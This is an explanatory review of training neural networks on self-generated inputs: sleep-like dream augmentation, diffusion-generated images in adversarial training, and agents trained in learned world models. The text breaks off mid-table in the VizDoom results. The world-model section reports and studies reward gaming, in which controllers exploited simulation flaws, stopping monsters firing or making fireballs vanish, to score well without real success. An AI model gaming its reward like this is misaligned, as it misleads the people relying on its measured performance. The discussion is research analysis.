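Deperrois and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, for 50 passes through the data. They repeated each run with four random initialisations. The encoder never received a label. To measure how useful its codes were, they froze it and trained a *linear readout* on the labelled, unoccluded training photographs. The readout is a single layer of weights from the code's 256 numbers to the ten classes. The table gives its average accuracy on clean test images, depending on which phases the network's training included.

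| Phases in training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Wake, NREM and REM | 58.25% | 78.92% |
| Wake and REM | 58.00% | 73.25% |
| Wake and NREM | 46.00% | 42.30% |
| Wake only | 42.25% | 41.93% |
| All three, with single memories and no noise in REM | 53.87% | 60.87% |

These accuracies are low for an image classifier. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning to Dream, Dreaming to Learn*, Deperrois reports about 75% and 93% for the same encoder when it trains on all the labels. The full model reaches 78% and 85% of those accuracies without using labels to train the encoder.

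The REM phase accounts for most of the clean accuracy. Deperrois and colleagues adjusted the training of the networks without REM, which made the comparison fairer than if they had only removed the phase. Those networks lost accuracy after about 25 passes, so they stabilised them by adding noise to the codes in the wake phase. Perturbed dreaming also interfered with clean accuracy when there was no REM phase, so they halved the weight of its loss.

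REM may not need to mix memories, although the last row of the table suggests that it does. In a further control, the generator started from pure noise, with no memories, and accuracy was about the same as with the mixture. Mixed memories without noise also did about as well. The benefit seems to come from making the generator produce convincing pictures from codes that did not occur in the wake phase. Deperrois and colleagues suspect that memories would be more useful to a network whose experience changes over time, but they did not test this.

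In the reviews that *eLife* published with the paper, Ari Benjamin questioned whether the training objectives were responsible for the results. Earlier theory had shown that neither autoencoding nor adversarial generation guarantees codes that a linear readout can classify. When they do produce such codes, the network's design or the constraints on its codes must be contributing, and the study tested only one design. The published version acknowledges this point. So REM clearly helps in this network, but it might help much less in another.

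### Accuracy on occluded images

To test robustness, the researchers covered 4-by-4-pixel squares of the test photographs with grey, raising the probability of covering each square from 0 to 100%. They did not retrain the readout, which had been trained only on clean photographs. They published the results as curves and gave exact numbers only for uncovered photographs.

On unoccluded CIFAR-10 images, the networks with and without perturbed dreaming have almost the same accuracy, 58.25% and 58.00%. As more of each image is covered, the network without perturbed dreaming loses accuracy much faster. When the whole image is covered, the network with perturbed dreaming is at chance, as any network would be. The pattern on SVHN is similar, but the network with perturbed dreaming starts 5.67 points ahead, so some of its advantage on occluded house numbers comes from better accuracy on house numbers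 in general. CIFAR-10 is therefore the cleaner evidence that perturbed dreaming improves robustness to occlusion.

The codes changed as expected from the loss. The researchers covered 30% of the squares in each photograph, measured the distance between its clean and covered codes, and divided this by the average distance between images of different classes. Removing the NREM phase increased this ratio significantly. Without the REM phase, clean and covered versions of a photograph still had similar codes, but the classes overlapped more.

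The network without NREM still had a sleep phase and trained on thousands of pictures it generated itself, but it was much more fragile than the network with NREM when parts of the photograph were missing. Generated data and offline training are therefore not enough to make a network robust, at least when the network is trained only to tell real pictures from generated ones.

Perturbed dreaming may also limit overfitting. In runs of 100 passes, networks without the NREM phase tended to lose clean accuracy late in training. This fits Hoel's overfitted brain hypothesis, but the occlusion may not be responsible, because the NREM phase changes several things at once.

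### Why practice on generated pictures carries over to photographs

The network practises on covered reconstructions, and the test uses covered photographs. Write $x'=G(z)$ for the reconstruction of a photograph $x$ with code $z$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|z-E(x\odot\omega)\|\;\le\;\|z-E(x'\odot\omega)\|+\|E(x'\odot\omega)-E(x\odot\omega)\|$$

The left side is the distance between the codes of the covered and clean photographs, which has to stay small in the test. Perturbed dreaming reduces the first term on the right. The second term is the error from using a reconstruction instead of the photograph, and it is small if the two look enough alike.

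If each number in the code has a standard deviation of 1, the codes of two unrelated photographs are typically $\sqrt{2\times256}\approx22.6$ apart. Suppose perturbed dreaming reduces the first term to 4 and the reconstruction adds 6. The covered photograph's code then lies within 10 of the clean one, and the readout will often still give the right label. With a poor reconstruction that added 20, the bound would be 24, which is too loose to be useful because it exceeds the typical distance between unrelated photographs.

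This is why the wake phase has to train the generator to reproduce photographs. Deperrois says in the thesis that the NREM phase would impair learning if the generated picture didn't match what the network had seen. The reconstructions are blurry, so the second term isn't zero.

It also suggests why codes were less robust to occlusion in another control, where the NREM phase used a mixture of two memories plus noise, as REM does, instead of single memories. A mixed code doesn't come from a real picture, so there is no $x$ to which the inequality could apply. The encoder learns to undo the generator on codes that real pictures may seldom produce. Deperrois and colleagues take the result as support for the idea that NREM sleep replays single experiences, but it would be expected from any method that needs correct targets, regardless of how brains work.

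### Training and testing on the same occlusions

Blake Richards, another *eLife* reviewer, liked the study very much but called the occlusion result "a wee bit trivial/obvious", because the network trains on occluded images during the NREM phase. Deperrois and colleagues replied that the phase is best understood as data augmentation that mainly protects against occlusion.

Richards's objection is right about transfer. The 4-pixel test squares are the same grey as the training squares, which ranged from 1 to 8 pixels. The researchers saw similar results with other square sizes, but this adds little because training included those sizes too. The result is less trivial in other respects. The network had never trained on a covered photograph, the readout had never received the code of a covered picture, and the test photographs were new. It was not certain in advance that a network could learn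 to ignore missing patches by training on its own blurry reconstructions, without labels.

It is harder to say whether generating the pictures was worthwhile. A fair test needs three comparisons, and the study included only the one with no extra training. Even that comparison changes the amount of training, since the encoder gets three weight updates per cycle with the NREM phase and two without it.

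The published controls don't include *unoccluded* replay, with every value in the mask set to 1. Recovering the code from an intact reconstruction trains the encoder to undo the generator, and this alone could improve the codes. It might explain the gain of 5.67 points on clean house numbers. It seems less likely to explain the whole occlusion result, because it wouldn't train the encoder to handle grey squares. Running this control would measure how much of each result is due to the occlusion.

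The comparison with *direct occlusion* is missing too. It would cover the real photographs with the same masks and train the encoder on

$$L_{\text{direct}}=\|E(x)-E(x\odot\omega)\|^2$$

with $E(x)$ held fixed as the target, as the stored code is in the NREM phase. This is the square of the left side of the inequality, so training would reduce the relevant distance directly and would pay no price for blur. Direct occlusion should therefore do at least as well as perturbed dreaming, and probably better. That isn't a theorem about the trained networks, since reconstructions might add useful variety, or the blur might discourage the encoder from relying on fine detail. Deperrois and colleagues have published their code, and the change needed for this test is small: in the NREM phase, use the batch of photographs where the program now uses the generator's output.

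If the two methods performed equally well, it would mean that a rough reconstruction is good enough for this kind of augmentation.

### Other corruptions and adversarial attacks

Occlusion is the only corruption in the study, which reports no tests on noise, blur, fog, changes in brightness or adversarial attacks. The researchers introduce occlusion as one example of natural perturbations, along with noise and changes of viewing angle. The title of their section on it refers to the robustness of the representations in general, but the evidence covers only occlusion.

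When the squares are 1 pixel wide, the mask turns individual pixels grey, which resembles impulse noise. Going by the experiments of Preble and colleagues, perturbed dreaming might therefore help with both impulse and Gaussian noise, but larger squares would probably do little for blur or rotation.

There is even less reason to expect robustness to attacks, because random grey squares almost never change an image in the directions an attacker would choose. Rice and colleagues, for example, found that blanking out patches gave no improvement over early stopping.

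Both gaps would be easy to fill. The encoder and readout form an ordinary deterministic classifier, so it can be tested on CIFAR-10-C and with AutoAttack without modification. But its clean accuracy is only about 58%, and robust accuracy can't exceed that, so comparing it with the leaders on RobustBench would mean little. It would be more useful to compare versions of this network trained with and without perturbed dreaming.

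Networks can also become robust to missing patches without occlusion training. The thesis cites two earlier studies in which feedback connections between layers improved recognition of occluded images, although those connections didn't learn to generate pictures. Combining such connections with perturbed dreaming would show whether the two together improve robustness more than either does alone.

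### The case for dream augmentation

Deperrois and colleagues call their method "dream augmentation." They prefer it to augmenting real images because the network doesn't need to store the originals and can do the augmentation offline, where it doesn't interfere with perception.

Storing codes and a generator instead of photographs saves a modest amount of space at this scale. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3,072 bytes, while its code of 256 numbers takes 1,024 at the usual 32-bit precision. The generator's roughly 1.7 million weights take another 6.8 million bytes, so this method saves space only beyond about 3,300 photographs. For all 50,000 training photographs, the codes and generator would take about 58 million bytes, compared with 154 million for the uncompressed photographs. Ordinary image compression would shrink the gap. Privacy doesn't clearly improve, because anyone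 with the codes and the generator can produce a rough copy of every photograph.

The experiments also don't test learning without the originals. The wake phase goes through all the real photographs 50 times, and each NREM phase replays only the 64 codes stored a moment earlier. On CIFAR-10, there are about 780 sleep phases per pass through the data. The memory never has to hold more than two batches of codes, or 128 codes.

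If the network kept codes for longer before replaying them, the encoder and generator could change so much that the old codes no longer matched them. The generator might then turn an old code into the wrong picture, and the encoder would learn to recover an outdated code from it. With a gap of only one batch, the networks barely change. Deperrois and colleagues found that swapping the NREM and REM phases made no difference to accuracy, and they think this may be because each phase changes the weights so little. They expect the order to matter with longer phases or larger updates.

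The argument about interference makes sense for an animal, because blacking out half its visual field would make predators harder to spot. But the model has no waking task for occlusion to disturb, so it can't be used to test for this benefit. The problem hardly arises for an engineer, because a program can train on a covered copy of a photograph while the network processes the uncovered original as usual. The study therefore shows that offline occlusion works, but not that it works better than online occlusion.

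### Labels, other distortions and negative examples

In a later chapter of the thesis, Deperrois gave the encoder labels during the wake phase, for anywhere from 100 images to the full training set, and ran each version with two initialisations. REM improved clean accuracy at almost every level, though less as the number of labels grew. Adding the NREM phase to wake training brought little or no improvement. He thinks this is probably because perturbed dreaming improves accuracy only on perturbed images. The chapter's results are for clean images, so they don't show whether perturbed dreaming still protects against occlusion when the encoder learns from labels, as most practical classifiers do.

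Richards suspected that the NREM phase would help more with clean images if it used a wider range of distortions, like those in *contrastive learning*, which trains an encoder to give similar codes to altered copies of the same image and different codes to different images. The thesis proposes two changes along these lines but leaves both to future work. One replaces or supplements the grey squares with flips, random crops and colour changes. The other adds negative examples by taking codes of other images from memory and training the encoder to keep the current code away from them. *Learning beyond sensations* (Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues, 2023) discusses contrastive dreaming alongside the adversarial kind.

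More varied distortions would also make a better robustness test, provided some were kept out of training. If a network trained on cropped and recoloured reconstructions did better on foggy photographs, Richards's objection would no longer apply. Researchers would still need to train a network on real photographs with the same distortions to find out whether the generator had contributed anything.

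## Adding generated images to adversarial training

Deperrois and colleagues' generator makes blurry copies of photographs that the network has just processed. Newer generators can make sharp, new pictures of cars and dogs, and since 2021 researchers have added millions of such pictures to adversarial training. This has improved robustness to adversarial attacks much more than any of the sleep-like methods has. The training has no offline phase, because a generator makes the pictures in advance and the classifier trains on them alongside the real photographs.

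### Making and mixing the images

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used three steps:

1. Train a generator on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, and train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the same photographs.
2. Generate a million or more images and label them with the ordinary classifier.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on a mixture of real and generated images.

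The generator is usually a *diffusion model*. During training, the model learns to predict random noise of varying strength that has been added to photographs. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Some diffusion models also take a class, such as "truck", as input and generate an image of that class, so step 2 needs no classifier to supply the labels.

Write $\tilde x$ for a generated image and $\tilde y$ for its label. The new classifier minimises

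$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f(\tilde x+\delta),\tilde y\big)$$

The attack perturbs both real photographs and generated images. The mixing ratio $\alpha$ is the share of real photographs in each batch. Training with $\alpha=1$ is ordinary adversarial training, and with $\alpha=0$ the classifier trains only on generated images.

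Suppose training runs for 400 passes of 50,000 images each, with $\alpha=0.3$ and a million generated images. The network processes 20 million images in total. Each real photograph comes up 120 times instead of 400, and each generated image comes up 14 times, so the network has much less chance to memorise individual images.

The best share of real images in each batch, $\alpha$, depends on the generator. A high $\alpha$ keeps the training images realistic, while a low one adds variety. Gowal and colleagues found that training only on a million images from a good diffusion model worked better than training only on the 50,000 photographs. When the generated images were crude, most of each batch had to be real.

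### From 57% to 74% on CIFAR-10

In 2020, the best network trained only on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 57.14% at 8/255. With additional real photographs from the web, the same design reached 65.87%. Those photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection its owners later withdrew because it contained offensive pictures.

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, added 10 million images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, to the training data and raised one network's robust accuracy from 53.1% to 60.6%. Earlier work with extra real photographs had reached 59.53%, but it used a smaller network, so the one-point difference doesn't show that generated images are better than real ones. Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10% with 100 million DDPM images.

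*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept nearly the same training method but switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM. Its best networks reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier CIFAR-100 networks reached 34.64% without outside data and 36.88% with it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) then reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 with more images and a larger network.

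| Generated images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 10 million | 2021 | 87.0% | 60.6% |
| 100 million | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so the robustness gains didn't require giving up clean accuracy. The 73.71% network still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, about two years later.

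The gains are much smaller on ImageNet. When Gowal and colleagues added 5 million generated images, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 40.04% to 42.31% after 100 passes, but only from 44.44% to 45.30% after 200 passes. A smaller network gained almost nothing. ImageNet already has over a million photographs, so a shortage of examples may matter less there. Five million generated images may also be too few for such varied pictures.

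### More images or more training

These gains could also come from extra weight updates or from interrupting robust overfitting. To control for both, Wang and colleagues gave every network the same number of updates, regardless of the number of generated images, and measured robust accuracy both at the end of training and at the point when the network performed best on a validation set. The table gives the results for a network with 36 million weights.

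| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best point | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million generated images therefore add nine points that neither extra updates nor early stopping can explain, and they eliminate robust overfitting. The last row understates the value of a very large collection, because this training run was only long enough to use about 14 million generated images, so most of the 50 million went unused.

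Longer training helps only when there are enough images. With 20 million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% after 400 passes to 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, doubling the length of training lowered it slightly, even at the best stopping point. Robust accuracy reached the record of 70.69% with a larger network of 267 million weights. Of the 16 points between the first row and the record, roughly nine came from the first million images, four from more images and longer training, and three from the larger network. This division is rough because batch sizes also changed and the effects probably depend on one another.

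Ordinary data augmentation doesn't have this effect. Wang and colleagues tried five methods on top of a million generated images, including blanked-out patches and learned combinations of distortions, and none did better than the usual crops and flips. Gowal and colleagues think that augmented copies stay too close to the originals. For each of 10,000 blends of training photographs, they searched the training photographs, test photographs and other blends for the most similar picture. For 90% of the blends, it was a training photograph. For DDPM images, it was a training photograph 29% of the time and a test photograph equally often, so DDPM doesn't mainly copy its training set.

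### Which generators help most

The *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) is a common measure of a generator's quality. It compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a network trained on ImageNet, and lower scores are better. Gowal and colleagues made a million images with each of several generators and used the best mixing ratio for each.

| Source of the added images | FID | Robust accuracy |
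|---|---|---|
| No added images | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian distribution for each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Better generators mostly help more, but DDPM images give a more robust classifier than StyleGAN2 images, even though StyleGAN2 has the better (lower) FID. Sehwag and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a small network on a million generated images and no real ones. Its robust accuracy was 53.1% with DDPM images and 45.0% with StyleGAN images, compared with 48.7% for real photographs. FID is a better guide when comparing settings of one generator. Wang and colleagues ran EDM with 5, 10 and 20 denoising steps. As the number of steps increased, FID fell from 35.54 to 2.48 to 1.82, and robust accuracy rose from 57.78% to 62.81% to 63.35%.

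Some generators help more than others partly because their images are more varied. When Gowal and colleagues trained a network only on BigGAN images, its robust accuracy was 52 points higher on new BigGAN images than on real test photographs. With DDPM images, the gap was 6 points. BigGAN images are probably too similar to one another, which makes them easy to classify but poor training data for classifying real photographs.

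Sehwag and colleagues also proved that a classifier has similar average robustness on similar sets of images. Let $r(x)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. Moving $x$ by some distance changes $r(x)$ by at most that distance. So if each real image is paired with a generated image of the same class, the average of $r$ over the real images and the average over the generated images differ by at most the average distance within the pairs. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest bound, and that smallest average is called the conditional Wasserstein distance.

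This distance is hard to compute for images, so they approximated it using a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated while an attacker perturbs both kinds. Without perturbations, even a four-layer network classified nearly 100% of images correctly for every generator, including DDPM. But with DDPM images, very small perturbations were enough to make the discriminator fail. A score based on how quickly the discriminator fails as perturbations grow ranked all seven generators correctly by usefulness, which FID did not.

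The score is more useful than the bound. Two photographs of different dogs differ by much more than any attack at 8/255 can change an image, so the bound could easily be too loose to guarantee anything for real images. The bound also doesn't imply that dissimilar images are useless.

### Images from a simple Gaussian

Gowal and colleagues used their crudest images to test whether generated inputs have to be realistic. For each class, they reduced each of the 5,000 training photographs to 200 numbers and computed the mean and covariance of those numbers. They then drew random samples from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance and converted them back into pictures. The pictures are so blurry that a person would struggle to recognise anything in them.

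Adding Gaussian images still improved robust accuracy by 0.93 points when 80% of each batch was real, and it helped at every ratio tested between 50% and 90% real images. Robust accuracy fell when Gaussian images made up more than half of the batch. Across ten networks trained without added images, the standard deviation was 0.39 points, so the improvement is small but probably not due to chance. DDPM images improved robust accuracy by 6.29 points. Generated images can therefore help a little without being realistic, but most of the benefit depends on realism.

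These pictures also have labels and, unlike pure noise, keep the typical colours and shapes of each class. SRC's random spikes have neither, so the Gaussian result offers little support for SRC.

Gowal and colleagues explain the result with a theoretical argument. A network with unlimited capacity can learn to be robust from a poor generator if the generator occasionally produces realistic images and the labels near them are correct, but a network with limited capacity has to use some of that capacity on unrealistic images. In one of their experiments, 99% of the training images were Gaussian, and the other 1% and the test images were BigGAN images, which represented real ones. The largest network beat the smallest by 17 points.

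Generated images can help even when their labels are imperfect. The 36-million-weight network reached 58.15% with DDPM images labelled by a classifier that was only 74% accurate on real test photographs, compared with 54.44% without added images.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

A simple model shows why adversarial training needs so much data. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, analysed a version of it, following earlier work. There are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and an image of class $y$ is $y\mu$ plus independent Gaussian noise on each value. The learner takes $n$ labelled images and averages them after reversing the signs of the images in class $-1$:

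$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i$$

It then labels a new image $x$ by the sign of $\hat\theta^\top x$.

Suppose an image has 3,072 values, every entry of $\mu$ is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. With one training image, each weight is 1 plus an error of about 5. On a new image, these errors are multiplied by random noise and largely cancel when added up. Scores for new images of class $+1$ average about 3,070, with a standard deviation of about 1,410, so the classifier is right about 98% of the time.

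With one training image, clean accuracy is good, but robust accuracy is only about 1%. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 lowers the score by half the sum of the absolute weights, or about 6,250, because the errors in the weights no longer cancel. With ten training images, those errors shrink to about 1.6, the attack lowers the score by only about 2,310, and robust accuracy rises to about 93%.

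The gap widens with the number of input values. Gowal and colleagues cite a proof that the data needed for robustness can grow polynomially with that number. Real photographs don't follow the proof's model of the data, but the results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with its conclusion. Their network trained without generated images had good clean accuracy, but by the end of training it was nearly 60 points more robust on training images than on test images.

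### Can a generator add information?

An obvious objection is that a generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs can't know anything that the photographs don't contain. The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem from information theory, makes this precise. Let $D$ be the true distribution of images, $S$ the training set and $G$ the generated images. If $G$ depends on $D$ only through $S$, then

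$$I(D;G)\le I(D;S)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(D;S,G)=I(D;S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Once a learner has the photographs, the generated images reveal nothing more about the true distribution.

The theorem does rule some things out. If no training photograph shows a car from below, any image the generator makes of that view is a guess. But the theorem limits what the best possible learner could do with the data, and adversarial training falls far short of that limit. Wang and colleagues' network was computed from the same 50,000 photographs, some random numbers and the researchers' design choices. The photographs must therefore have contained enough information for 70.69%, although earlier adversarial training reached only 57.14% with them.

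(Some outside information does get in through the design choices. For example, Wang and colleagues chose the number of denoising steps partly by FID, which relies on a network trained on ImageNet. This is unlikely to account for much.)

A generator can help by adding useful assumptions about the data. In the simple model with a single training image, a generator that estimates each of the 3,072 entries of $\mu$ separately produces images centred on that one noisy example. A classifier that averages a million of them ends up with the same bad weights and about 1% robust accuracy. If the generator is instead built on the assumption that all the entries of $\mu$ are equal, it can average the 3,072 noisy values and estimate their common mean to within about 0.09. A classifier trained on its images gets nearly equal weights and close to 100% robust accuracy.

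Both generators had the same information, but only the second relied on an assumption that happened to be true. If half of the entries had been $-1$, its estimate would have been close to zero and its images useless.

The assumption could also have been built directly into the classifier, without a generator. One plausible reason that diffusion models contribute something image classifiers lack is their training task. A label with ten possible values carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while a diffusion model has to predict the noise at every pixel and so must learn how whole pictures fit together. None of these experiments isolates that cause. The argument also covers only a single round of generation, and errors can build up when models train repeatedly on their own output.

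In this simple model, the best images to generate don't exactly match the real distribution. Ouyang and colleagues show that when generated images are plentiful and every entry of $\mu$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the best class means for robustness are $\pm c(\mu-\epsilon\mathbf 1)$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and a larger $c$ is better. Subtracting $\epsilon$ removes the part of each entry that an attacker could cancel, and increasing $c$ moves the two classes further apart. They used this idea to steer a diffusion model towards images whose classes are easier to distinguish, and report good results on real datasets. Closeness to the real data is therefore a useful guide but probably not the ideal target.

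Training the generator on outside data can improve robustness much more than training it only on the classifier's own dataset. TinyImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 100,000 small training images. Gowal and colleagues measured 21.56% robust accuracy on it without generated images. Wang and colleagues reached 23.40% with a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and 31.30% with one trained on all of ImageNet. The ratio of original to generated images differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of eight points. The ImageNet generator's result shouldn't count as evidence for self-generated inputs.

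### Generated images without the attack

Without the attack step, generated images would probably do little for adversarial robustness, because ordinary training doesn't penalise the weights that an attacker exploits. Gowal and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite a common belief that generated images lack the variety needed to improve even an ordinary classifier's clean accuracy.

Sehwag and colleagues ran the closest test, but replaced the attack with random noise. They used *randomised smoothing*, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and the most common label becomes the prediction. If the majority is large enough, one can prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction. They trained the classifier by penalising changes in its output when Gaussian noise was added to the input.

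For perturbations with an $\ell_2$ size of 110/255, the guarantee covered 58.6% of test images when the network trained only on CIFAR-10, 63.8% with half a million extra real photographs, and 66.2% with 10 million generated images. So generated images can improve robustness without an attack during training. But this method also needs the noise and the vote, and the perturbations are smaller than in the usual CIFAR-10 tests, so the result doesn't show that generated images are enough on their own.

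Evidence on natural corruptions is limited. Gowal and colleagues tested only adversarial attacks. They mention DeepAugment, an earlier method that trains a classifier on images distorted by randomly altering the weights of an image-to-image network. It improves robustness to common corruptions but not to adversarial perturbations. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* reports that synthetic images with altered styles also improve robustness to corruptions. The distortions in both methods resemble the corruptions far more than an attack at 8/255 does.

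Adding generated images to adversarial training raises clean accuracy, which should raise accuracy on mild corruptions too. Testing the published networks on CIFAR-10-C would take little compute and would show whether they also lose less accuracy on fog or blur than networks adversarially trained without generated images.

### What it costs

Generating the images took a lot of compute at first. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that 100 million DDPM images would take more than 99 GPU days. EDM is much faster because it needs only about 20 denoising steps per image.

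Training the classifier also takes a lot of computation. Gowal and colleagues needed 6 hours on 32 TPU cores to train their largest network for 400 passes, and the record run took 2,000 passes, or about 30 hours at the same speed. Wang and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs for their largest network. Bartoldson and colleagues needed over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations for theirs, even though CIFAR-10 contains only tiny pictures in ten classes. They estimate that training a language model with 6.7 billion weights takes about $4\times10^{22}$ operations, at most 40 times as many.

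Some of this compute was wasted. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network on up to 100 million images from generators of different quality, and fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula of the form

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is now the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. A worse generator raises both $E$ and $B$. With good images, the best use of additional compute is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate.

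According to the formula, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for its training budget. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59%. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%. This beats the 2023 record and confirms that good generated images can replace real photographs.

### A limit near 90%

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% even with perfect generated images and unlimited compute. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate at 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The exact figures are very uncertain because they come from extrapolating a curve, fitted to one family of networks and one training method, by about nine orders of magnitude. But they are strong evidence that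 more images and larger networks alone won't solve the problem with any realistic amount of compute.

The researchers then checked whether people could do better than their best network, which misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers labelled those attacked images by eye. Assuming that people would get all the others right, average human accuracy on the full test set was 90.46%. People did much better on the same 2,629 images before the attack, so the perturbations must have caused many of their errors.

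In 727 cases, the researchers judged that the attacked image no longer matched its label. Some of these images had become unrecognisable, and others clearly showed a different class, such as a horse turned into another animal. This happens because the attack targets a robust network, and fooling such a network within 8/255 often requires changing features that people rely on too.

The close match between the human score and the predicted limit may be partly a coincidence. Three people from one team are a small sample, and the attack was designed to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. Still, 100% is the wrong target for this test because of the invalid images. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%, leaving the network 17 points behind.

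## Training agents inside noisy learned simulations

A generator can also produce practice material for an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot. The agent's actions affect what it observes next, so the generator has to predict the result of each action. Researchers call such a generator a *world model*. An agent that trains in a flawed simulation tends to learn behaviour that works only because of the flaws, and adding noise to the world model can make such behaviour less rewarding. This use of noise doesn't arise with image classifiers.

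### Learning from predicted experience

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, over and over. Its *policy* is the rule that picks the action, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. With a world model, training works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the real environment, and a program records what happens.
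2. The world model learns from these records to predict the next observation and the reward.
3. The policy picks an action, the model predicts the result, and this prediction becomes the starting point for the next action. A chain of such predictions is a *rollout*.
4. A learning algorithm changes the policy so that it earns more reward in the rollouts.
5. The agent uses the new policy in the real environment.

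Steps 3 and 4 are an offline phase with self-generated inputs. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) traces the idea to Dyna, a 1990 system by Richard Sutton that alternated between real and predicted experience. The main attraction is that training on predictions avoids much of the expense of crashing real robots.

### How a policy exploits model errors

Write $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ for the average total reward of a policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$ for its average in the simulation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

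$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi)>J_{\text{real}}(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\text{model}}(\pi')>J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

Training in the simulation then prefers $\pi'$, which is worse in reality.

Optimisation makes this problem larger than you would expect from the model's average error. Suppose a search compares 1,000 policies that are equally good in reality, and the model misjudges each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 100 points. The errors average about zero across the policies, but the search picks the one with the highest simulated score, which the model overrates by about 324 points on average. The winning policy also tends to visit states that the recorded data doesn't cover, where the model's predictions are least reliable.

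*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, for large sets of policies, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in their true order or gives them all the same score. The theorem does not show how much harm the wrong rankings do. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid errors above a chosen size.

### The VizDoom experiment

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tested whether noise reduces exploitation. They used a scenario from VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, in which the player must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a limit of 2,100 (about a minute), and an average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

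The simulation was learned from 10,000 recorded games in which the player moved at random. A variational autoencoder learned to compress each frame into a code of 64 numbers, and a recurrent network learned to predict the next code and whether the player was about to die. The policy was a linear controller with 1,088 weights, which received the code and the recurrent network's internal state. The controller trained only in the simulation, never on the real game. An evolutionary search tried 64 versions of it at a time, scored each on 16 simulated games and varied the best ones.

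In early runs, the search found controllers whose movements kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. Others made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that such flaws were easier to find because the controller had access to the model's internal state.

Their remedy relied on the form of the predictions. The recurrent network doesn't predict a single next code. It predicts a mixture of five Gaussian distributions with weights $p_k$ and variances $\sigma_k^2$, and the program draws the next code from this mixture. Different parts of the mixture can stand for different events, such as a monster firing or holding fire. A *temperature* $\tau$ controls the randomness of the draw. In the formula they took from an earlier drawing program, which *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings* (2017) describes, the weights and variances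 become

$$p_k(\tau)=\frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}},\qquad \sigma_k^2(\tau)=\tau\,\sigma_k^2$$

At a temperature of $\tau=1$, the program samples from the distribution as the network learned it. Lower temperatures favour the most likely outcome, and higher ones make rare outcomes more common.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested each one on 100 real games. The table gives each controller's average score and standard deviation across those games.

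| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
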